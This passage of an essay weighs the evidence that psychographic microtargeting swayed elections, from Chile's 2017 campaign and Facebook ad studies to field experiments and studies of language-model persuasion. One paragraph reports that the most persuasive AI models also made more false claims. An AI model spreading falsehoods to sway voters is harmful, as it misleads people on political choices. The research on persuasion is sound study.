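In the same slides, Hilbert pointed to Chile, where Sebastián Piñera won the presidency in December 2017 with help from the data firm Instagis. Gómez Aguirre (2023) studied that campaign in *Uso intensivo de datos para la movilización electoral*, using documents, press reports and interviews with advisers and experts. Piñera paid about 118 million pesos, roughly $190,000, for the firm's software and an application that segmented voters.

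Instagis monitored public Facebook pages with political content and inferred people's politics from their likes and comments. It matched their names to the electoral roll to get their national identity numbers, then added public data such as the socioeconomic level of their block. This let the campaign sort voters into Piñera supporters, undecided voters and lost ones. The campaign could then reach them through Facebook's Custom Audiences or a call centre, and maps of each block showed volunteers which doors to knock on.

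Piñera's campaign sent supporters material to pass on. It showed undecided voters the mistakes of his opponent, Alejandro Guillier, and warnings of "Chilezuela", a Chile that would end up like Venezuela. It tried to make lost voters less sure of their choice. These messages appealed to fear, but the campaign chose their recipients by political preference. One adviser described surveys that included a "psychological profile", though the questions he mentioned were about local politicians and the qualities a leader should have. Likes also predict political views more accurately than they predict personality, as Kosinski's models showed.

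The people involved disagreed about how new this was. Piñera's digital chief, Pablo Matamoros, compared it to handing out leaflets, and Gómez Aguirre ranks digital technology third among the campaign's channels, behind television and direct contact with voters. After Piñera won only 36.64 per cent in the first round, his team reorganised its fieldwork and sent politicians to street markets and front doors. Gómez Aguirre says that she could not measure the technology's effect on turnout, but she concludes that the campaign won over voters from the centre and left, and that "Chilezuela" frightened many people. Her evidence for this is mostly what advisers and experts believed, and they could not have known because so much else changed between the two rounds.

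## Whether targeted messages change votes

If a campaign brainwashed voters, its messages must have changed how they voted or whether they voted. Researchers call such a change a persuasion effect and measure it by comparing people who received the message with people who did not. If a candidate has the support of 47 per cent of people who never saw an advertisement and 48 per cent of comparable people who did, the effect is one percentage point. Hilbert's account also requires a message fitted to a person's fears to work better than the best message the campaign could send to everyone, because otherwise the profile adds nothing.

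### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from consumer advertising. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Because Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, the researchers used the myPersonality data to find pages whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait, then aimed advertisements at people who liked those pages. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

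The first campaign advertised beauty products to women. The researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Of the 3.1 million women reached, 390 bought something. Women who saw an advertisement matched to their audience's personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, though no more likely to click. Matching raised purchases from about 10 to about 15 per 100,000 women.

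The second campaign promoted a crossword app to 84,176 people, with messages written for people high or low in openness. Matching the message to the audience raised the share who installed the app from 0.51 to 0.66 per cent, and most of the gain came from people low in openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to people whose likes suggested introversion. Of those shown a soothing message, 0.37 per cent installed the game, compared with 0.32 per cent of those shown the company's usual message. This campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the soothing message may have worked partly because it was a better advertisement for anyone.

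Gains like these can matter to a shop. The advertisements designed for extraverts cost £8.32 per purchase when extraverts saw them and £15.93 when introverts did. But buying a cosmetic or installing a free game is a much smaller decision than changing sides in a presidential election. Also, none of the advertising campaigns tested neuroticism, the trait behind Hilbert's claim about fear.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in a 2018 letter to the journal that published the study. They pointed out that Facebook's software tries to show an advertisement to the people most likely to respond within the audience an advertiser selects, rather than to a random part of that audience. If the software found people more inclined to buy for the matched advertisements than for the mismatched ones, matching would seem to work even if personality made no difference. Delivery was uneven in the crossword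 campaign. Within the audience low in openness, the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one reached 8,926, whereas random assignment would have split them about equally.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that such software can threaten field studies in general, but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. The pattern gives them some support, because each kind of advertisement did better with the audience it was designed for. That would not happen if the only difference were that one advertisement was better or one audience more responsive. The results also held when the researchers controlled for age. But controlling for age cannot correct for unmeasured differences, and Facebook's software has much more information about its users than their age.

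### Facebook prices and Trump's vote

*Politics in the Facebook Era* (Liberini, Redoano and colleagues, 2020) studied the 2016 election. Facebook sells advertising space by auction, so the price of reaching a group rises when more advertisers want to reach it. The researchers collected daily prices for audiences defined by characteristics such as gender and political leaning, and treated higher prices as a sign of more intense campaigning. They matched these prices to 2,414 voters in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that interviewed them before and after the election.

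According to SINC, an early version of the study found that targeted advertising made an unaligned voter at least five percentage points more likely to choose Trump. The researchers found no similar benefit for Clinton and said they lacked the data to explain why. The effect was strongest among regular Facebook users and voters without a university education. The title of a 2018 briefing by Liberini and colleagues said that the advertisements had helped Trump win.

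The study's design cannot support that conclusion. The price of an advertisement does not identify its buyer, and Trump, Clinton and businesses were all bidding in the same auctions. Nobody recorded which advertisements the voters saw, and the researchers relied on what voters said about their Facebook use. Campaigns also bid most to reach the people they expect to win over. If undecided conservatives were already moving towards Trump, and his campaign noticed and bid to reach them, prices and Trump votes would rise together even if the advertisements had no effect.

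This kind of error can be large. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested whether common statistical methods could recover the results of 15 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook without using the random assignment. The methods overestimated how well the advertisements worked, and in half of the experiments every method was wrong by a factor of three. Liberini and colleagues faced the same basic problem, though they used a different method, so their error may differ in size.

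SINC went further in its headline, which said the advertising had increased Trump's voters by 10 per cent. Trump received about 63 million votes, so if the headline were right, some 5.7 million of them would have come from $44 million of Facebook advertising, at less than $8 each. Large randomised experiments give no reason to expect an effect of this size.

### What random assignment shows

The most sceptical estimate comes from Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns contacted some voters and left comparable voters alone. Their best estimate of the effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero percentage points. Contact months before the election sometimes changed opinions, but those changes had faded by election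 day.

They found an exception that favours targeting. A campaign could win votes when the opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign first identified the voters who would respond to hearing about it. It identified them by testing the message on a sample of voters, which requires no theory of personality. Most of the experiments involved canvassing, phone calls or mail, so they are weaker evidence about online advertising.

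Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested video advertisements in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. They ran 59 experiments, most of them during the 2016 campaign, in which about 34,000 people saw either political advertisements or an unrelated commercial. The political advertisements moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, and moved opinions of the candidates by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. If matching advertisements to people were very powerful, the results should have varied more.

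Both of these could miss the cumulative effect of months of advertising. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied that effect in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. In 2020 a progressive organisation spent $8.9 million on eight months of advertising against Trump in five closely fought states. The campaign covered two million voters it considered persuadable. A randomly chosen control group received none of its advertisements, while people in the treated group saw an average of 754.

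Overall turnout did not change detectably. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point gap was barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers measured turnout from public records, which do not show whether anyone switched candidates. Still, the targeted digital advertising was about as heavy as a campaign is likely to deliver.

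According to the Cato Institute, digital advertising rose from 2 or 3 per cent of American political advertising in 2016 to 18 per cent in 2020, when it cost $1.6 billion. A research team that included Allcott and Gentzkow recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and persuaded Meta, which owns both platforms, to remove political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to each party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money.

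The experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if the advertisements disappeared for everyone, because the participants' friends still saw them and television was unchanged. By 2020 most Americans had also had four years to make up their minds about Trump, though Coppock and colleagues' results from 2016 weaken the argument that voters were much easier to persuade then.

Discouraging people from voting may work differently from persuading them. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, reports a study of undisclosed advertisements from the 2016 campaign that aimed to keep people at home. The advertisements went disproportionately to particular demographic groups, and people who saw them were less likely to vote than those who did not. This is the most direct evidence so far that such advertising may have mattered in 2016. But advertisers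 chose who saw the messages, and they had reason to choose people whose commitment to voting was already weak and who might have stayed at home anyway.

### Whether tailoring adds anything

An advertisement may persuade people without being tailored to them, so experiments on tailoring need to compare tailored messages with a good untailored one. Tappin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested a set of advertisements on many people and used machine learning to predict which one would work best on whom. They then showed new participants either the advertisement chosen for someone like them, the single best advertisement overall, or one picked at random.

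When all the advertisements addressed the same policy, choosing one to suit each person was on average at least 70 per cent more effective than the alternatives. The effects were small, however. If the best general message moved opinion by one point, the targeted message would move it by about 1.7. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested, and using more than one personal characteristic added nothing. A campaign that knew only each voter's party could have had most of the benefit without using 570 data points on likes.

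Language models can now write a new message for each person, which comes closer to what Hilbert described than anything the Trump campaign could do in 2016. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with 8,587 people in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 use participants' demographic and political details to write messages on four political issues. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them did not help. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

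*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalising the conversations made them more persuasive, but by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

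In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a conversation with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points. The points measure changes in stated preference, not the percentage of voters who switched. Even so, these effects are several times larger than those of ordinary advertisements. They came from extended arguments with people who had agreed to take part, not from brief messages that play on a hidden fear.

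Research on political advertisements gives some support to personality matching. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes experiments with real messages from a pool of 1,552 that Facebook users in Britain could have seen between December 2019 and December 2021. A language model scored each message's text for its appeal to people high or low in openness. Participants found the matched messages more persuasive, and a pop-up warning about microtargeting did not remove the advantage. But people's reactions to a message are much easier to shift than their votes, and openness is the trait that Facebook likes predict best.

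### What a small effect could do in 2016

A small effect can still decide a close election. Trump won Wisconsin by 22,748 votes, Michigan by 10,704 and Pennsylvania by 44,292. Clinton needed all three states to win, because losing only Michigan and Pennsylvania would still have left Trump with the required 270 electoral votes.

Suppose Trump's advertisements moved 0.7 per cent of the people they reached, the average that Coppock and colleagues found, and that everyone they moved would otherwise have voted for Clinton. Each of these voters changes the margin by two votes, because Clinton loses one and Trump gains one. The number of voters the advertisements had to reach is the margin divided by 2 × 0.007.

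| State | Trump's margin in votes | Voters the advertisements had to reach | Share of all who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 1.62 million | 55% |
| Michigan | 10,704 | 0.76 million | 16% |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 3.16 million | 51% |

A campaign could conceivably reach half the voters in a state, so an effect too small to distinguish from zero in 59 experiments could in principle have made Trump president. This assumes that the effect lasted until election day, that it was no weaker in a crowded news feed than in a survey, and that Clinton's advertising won none of those voters back.

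The case that psychographic profiling decided the election is harder to make, because only the votes it added count. If profiling made the advertisements a fifth more effective, it added 0.14 percentage points to their effect. Even if the advertisements had reached every voter in Wisconsin, that would have changed the margin there by about 8,300 votes, well short of the 22,748 by which Trump won the state. On the same assumptions, profiling could have changed the result in Michigan but not in Pennsylvania.

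The same arithmetic applies to a late news story, an extra rally or bad weather in Milwaukee. Almost any influence could have decided an election this close, so the narrow margin is not evidence that any particular one did.

### Scholars who doubted the story

Some researchers thought the debate rested on a wrong premise. In *Euforia y pesimismo en tiempos de internet*, Maquet (2020), then a student at the University of Chile, observed that public debate had swung from euphoria about technology to pessimism. In 2012 MIT Technology Review announced on its cover that big data would save politics, and a few years later people blamed social media for Trump, Brexit and Jair Bolsonaro's victory in Brazil. Maquet argued that in both periods people treated technology as a force that acts on society from outside.

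He thought it was easier to say that Trump won because of Facebook than to find out why some Americans were ready to listen to attacks on globalisation. He wrote that Nazism did not arise because of radio or Goebbels. He also recalled that in the 1940s the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found that people mostly noticed and remembered messages that fitted their existing views, and that personal contact influenced them more than the media did.

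Maquet offers no estimate of his own and would rather drop the idea of media "effects" altogether. That goes too far, because an experiment can measure whether a message changed anything without assuming that its audience is passive. But his question about why people listened is a good one to ask Hilbert, who himself said that people hear what they want to hear.

Suárez-Gonzalo, in Barcelona, gave more specific reasons for doubt. Likes may give a distorted picture of a person, and Cambridge Analytica's messages competed with television, false stories, economic grievances and the actions of the FBI's director. She thought the messages' separate influence would be very hard to measure. She also thought that trying to measure it distracted from the more serious problem of an industry that collects personal data to influence people, an objection that holds even if the industry never changed a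 vote.

### Hilbert's own evidence

In his 2018 article, Hilbert cited three works for the claim that digital manipulation had repeatedly influenced elections: the study of bots in the 2016 campaign, a news article in Science about researchers looking for bots in the German election, and an experiment he had run himself.

Hilbert, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating with Algorithms*, studied 73 students at an American university. The students ranked campaign topics by their own interest or by how likely their friends were to share them. For each student, the researchers set up a new YouTube account and searched for those topics until YouTube's recommendations adapted. The students then spent 20 minutes watching five of the recommended videos. Before and after watching, they reported how often they felt anger, fear, disgust, joy and sadness towards Clinton and Trump, and how positive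 or negative they felt overall.

The researchers wanted to know how much the emotions in the videos revealed about a student's later feelings, beyond what the student's earlier feelings already revealed. They measured this with transfer entropy:

T = H(later feelings | earlier feelings) − H(later feelings | earlier feelings, videos)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. The researchers classed each feeling only as high or low, so T could be at most one bit. Across all the students, the only statistically significant result in this direction was for overall positive or negative feeling, at about 0.05 bits. The result for fear was not significant, and the software that rated the videos was poor at recognising fear. Its fear scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.23.

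Transfer entropy measures how strong a connection is but not whether it is positive or negative, so the result does not show whether the videos made students like a candidate more or less. All the students watched recommended videos, so there was no comparison group. The researchers did not look at psychological differences between the students, and listed this as a limitation. The experiment also could not have measured an effect on anyone's vote, because it took place from 14 to 18 November 2016, the week after the election.
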